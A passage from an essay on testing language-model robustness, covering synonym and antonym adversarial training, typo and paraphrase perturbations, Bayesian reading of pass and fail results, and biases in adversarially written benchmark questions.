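| BERT | Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT | With random synonyms | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT | With synonyms and antonyms | 84.0% | 26.7% | 35.5% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa | With random synonyms | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa | With synonyms and antonyms | 87.2% | 27.3% | 38.7% |

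Training on random synonyms made both models far more robust to rewording but also more likely to miss a reversal of meaning. Anyone who measured only the synonym attack would have seen only the improvement. Some antonyms don't change the correct answer, which inflates the last column, but this happens for every kind of training.

The balanced method adds two terms to the ordinary training loss. If $d$ is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, $x_s$ the version with synonyms and $x_a$ the version with an antonym, the loss is

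$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, d(x, x_s) + \beta \max\left(0,\; m - d(x, x_a)\right)$$

The first added term pulls the synonym version towards the original. The second pushes the antonym version away until it is at least a distance $m$ from the original. Training with these terms reduced both kinds of error compared with ordinary training, though it protected less well against synonyms than training on synonyms alone.

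The trade-off can be avoided. A milder form of training against synonyms lowered the synonym attack's success rate on BERT to 21.7% and left the antonym attack's success rate at 56.5%.

### Each perturbation finds its own failures

Researchers already have strong evidence that models fail on clean text because of its content. Quizbowl writers found such failures in 2018, and small changes to competition problems exposed others in 2024 models. It is still unclear whether better perturbations of the wording could have exposed the same failures.

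Wallace and colleagues argue that attacks generated by a rule or program can miss failures of understanding, because the examples can be no more varied than what the rule or program can produce. For example, swapping letters will never produce a question about whom the memorial at the site of the "I Have a Dream" speech honours.

Even different kinds of typos reveal different weaknesses. After training on scrambled German words, Belinkov and Bisk's charCNN scored 33.56 on scrambled text but 3.00 on text with keyboard typos. After training on keyboard typos, it scored 33.28 on those and 1.16 on scrambled text. It scored around 30 on all three kinds of error only after training on a mixture of scrambling, keyboard typos and natural errors. Of about 40 natural German errors the researchers examined, 34% involved spelling by sound, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were missing letters.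 They designed none of their artificial rules to produce either kind of error.

Models also differ in which rewordings they fail on. In Thomas and Thomas's test, one rule swaps the sides of a comparison, so that "√x ≥ 0" becomes "0 ≤ √x". Claude Sonnet got 16.7% of these versions wrong, and GPT-4o got none wrong. Another rule replaces a term with its definition, such as "prime" with a statement about divisors. GPT-4o failed on 10.0% of those versions and Claude Sonnet on 6% to 8%. None of the nine models was best on all eight kinds of rewording, so the choice of rewordings partly determines which model looks most robust.

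The language model in *GLARE* shows the risk of testing with familiar rewordings. Its training questions already varied in synonyms and phrasing, and the consistency test used similar changes. On 182 questions with less familiar phrasing, it gave the right result for only 45.1%. It correctly answered 12% of the informal questions, such as those beginning "yo how many", and none of the seven with double negation. Wording does not explain the whole drop, because some questions also required several steps or used extreme values.

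Most paraphrase tests still use fixed kinds of rewording. Yu and colleagues, who trained a model to search for harmful paraphrases, note that earlier studies typically relied on predefined strategies and filters for similarity or diversity.

### A failure tells us more than a pass

Shaib and colleagues' experiment seems to contradict the argument. Their OLMo-2 models lost more than half of their accuracy when a question used another topic's sentence pattern, which suggests that the models weren't relying on the question's meaning. If so, a change of wording exposed a failure of understanding.

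It did, but this is compatible with the conclusion, which is about models that pass. Let $U$ stand for "the model understands this kind of question". By Bayes' rule, a pass changes the odds of $U$ as follows:

$$\frac{P(U \mid \text{pass})}{P(\neg U \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid U)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \neg U)} \cdot \frac{P(U)}{P(\neg U)}$$

Suppose 95% of the models that understand a kind of question pass a surface test, but so do 60% of those that don't (both figures are invented). If we start with a 50% probability that a model understands, a pass raises it to only 61%. A failure would instead lower it to 11%, because models that understand the questions rarely fail.

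A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks understanding if a model that understands would rarely fail in the same way. *RoParQ* (2025) suggests that models give inconsistent answers to reworded questions because they have memorised answer patterns tied to particular phrasings. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), the probabilities that most of the models gave to the possible answers varied widely between paraphrases of the same sentence. The paper takes this as confirmation that the models lack robust causal understanding, but guessing can cause the same variation.

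Thomas and Thomas reduce this problem by counting only theorems that a model judges correctly in their original form. Of the 43 theorems that every model got right, at least one rewording changed Claude Haiku 4.5's answer on 18 and DeepSeek V3's on two. The models' results on the original statements were identical, so ordinary accuracy would not have shown this difference.

The 42% figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 makes its performance sound worse than it is. Each theorem had about six rewordings, so an error rate of only 9% on each would produce at least one error on about 42% of the theorems, if the errors were independent. A single correct answer to the original may also have been luck. Even so, the gap between the two models is large, and a test that kept the content fixed detected it.

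Passing a surface attack becomes less informative once developers train models to pass. *RoParQ* reports that training on paraphrases made small models about as consistent as larger ones. If such training raised the pass rate of models without understanding from 60% to 90%, a pass in the example would raise the probability of understanding from 50% to just 51%.

### Do typos test reasoning after all?

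Typos do the most harm in multi-step maths problems, but Zhu and colleagues conclude that the damage is confined to the input and the models' reasoning is intact. When they replaced the fragments of each misspelled word with the tokens of the correct word, all four models regained the accuracy they had without typos.

An experiment that restores the original tokens can't show much, because this amounts to asking the clean question. Any model would return to its clean accuracy, even one whose reasoning a misspelling easily disrupts.

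A simpler reason typos lower accuracy more on long problems is that these contain more facts to misread. Suppose typos give a model a 5% chance of misreading each essential fact, independently of the others. It will then read a problem with one essential fact correctly 95% of the time, but a problem with six only $0.95^6$, or 74%, of the time, even if it reasons equally well about both.

Still, reading and reasoning are not fully separate. A person who reads that Janet bakes muffins "width four" eggs knows that "width" makes no sense there and works out that the writer meant "with". Recovering the content can therefore require some understanding of it, and a typo test measures that understanding to a degree. Surface attacks do test only the recovery of content, but this recovery is sometimes harder than it seems.

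A typo test can't show what a model would get wrong without typos. To find out whether typos do more harm when the reasoning is harder, researchers would need easy and hard versions of the same problems with the same number of essential facts, each tested with and without typos. If typos reduced accuracy more on the hard versions, misread facts alone couldn't explain the difference.

### Can language models write the content-based questions?

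In 2018, programs could replace letters or rearrange a sentence, but they couldn't write fair new questions. Current language models can, which weakens the claim that automatic methods find only a narrow range of failures. Wallace and colleagues anticipated this when they suggested training programs to imitate their writers' edits. The RIDE program now rewrites maths problems to make them harder, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the reversed programming tasks in which many models failed to detect the reversal.

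The main difficulty now is checking that rewordings preserve the meaning. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings for *FormInv*, with instructions to keep the answer the same. One kind replaced logical connectives, such as changing "if and only if" to "exactly when". Thomas and Thomas audited 15 of these and found that 47% had changed the meaning.

To find faulty rewordings, a program compared the answers of nine models and flagged a rewording for review if at least six of them judged the original correctly and the rewording incorrectly. A similar rule found four faulty rewordings in 129 groups of questions from MathCheck, a published maths test. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

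Under this method, a faithful rewording that misleads nearly every model meets the same condition as a faulty one, even though it is the kind of adversarial example a tester hopes to find. A person still has to decide whether the rewording is faithful.

Writing questions automatically makes content-based failures easier to look for, but it doesn't guarantee variety. For example, RIDE's rewrites hardly affected the best models of 2025, whereas human writers could still write questions that strong systems got wrong that year.

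### Biases in questions that people write to defeat a model

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that collecting examples on which models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful test. A test made only of such examples leaves out every skill the target model has already mastered, even if the task depends on it.

Suppose an old system fails 100 of 1,000 questions, and a test keeps only those 100. A new system answers 50 of them correctly but fails 200 of the 900 questions that the test left out. The new system scores 50% on the test and the old one scores zero, even though the new system makes 250 errors on all 1,000 questions and the old one makes 100.

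Bowman and Dahl prefer larger, carefully checked tests that cover the whole task. They also see a place for adversarial competitions that compare several systems by how hard it is to write valid questions that each one gets wrong. This avoids putting one system at a disadvantage by making it the only target.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, measured how a target model changes the questions people write. They randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages, either without a model or with a 15-cent bonus for each question that the target model, BERT or ELECTRA, answered incorrectly. Because the assignment was random, any differences between the questions must come from the method or from chance.

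Writers who worked against BERT avoided the kinds of questions it answered well. Among 1,130 questions that defeated it, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in a set of equal size written without a model. In samples of 100, 11 of the questions that defeated BERT required numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of those written without a model. Some writers took shortcuts and asked about the passage itself, such as which number in it was one less than the largest. The researchers removed most of these questions.

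The team then trained models on the different sets of questions. RoBERTa did better on other adversarial questions after training on the questions that had defeated BERT than after training on ordinary ones. On one earlier adversarial test, it got 21.9% exactly right, compared with 12.8% after ordinary training. But on nine of 12 other question-answering datasets, most of them not adversarial, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions. On biomedical questions, for example, it got 35.1% exactly right, compared with 23.5% after training on questions that had defeated it.

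Training on adversarial questions can still help. Models trained on the examples from *Adversarial NLI* (2019) set new records on existing tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Kaushik and colleagues found that the disadvantage of training on adversarial questions shrank on some datasets when they mixed those questions with the original training data.

Adversarially written questions can make a good test even if they are poor training data, so these results don't refute the case for writing them, but they limit what can be concluded from the scores. A set with few "when" questions can show that a model fails at numerical reasoning, but the model's average score on that set is a poor guide to how often it would fail on ordinary questions. Surface tests have an advantage here, because adding random typos to a representative set of questions can show how often typing errors would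 make a model fail in ordinary use.

### Why robustness to wording matters in itself

Some people test models on typos because their users make them, so they don't need to draw conclusions about understanding. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which is about people who go to court without a lawyer, tested three models on legal questions with a typo in every second, third or fourth word, and all three reasoned less accurately. The experiment was small and the typos were unusually dense, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is in practice. Still, people who represent themselves may struggle to notice a wrong answer.

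*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) calls consistency a core requirement for reliable language systems and criticises studies that report only average changes in accuracy. Even when average accuracy stays the same, two people who ask the same question in different words may get different advice.

Attackers have little reason to care whether a filter understands a message. Someone who wants to get an abusive message past a filter will use a misspelling if it works and a more elaborate disguise if it doesn't. Even a filter that understood every unaltered message would fail at its job if inserting one space could get an abusive message through.
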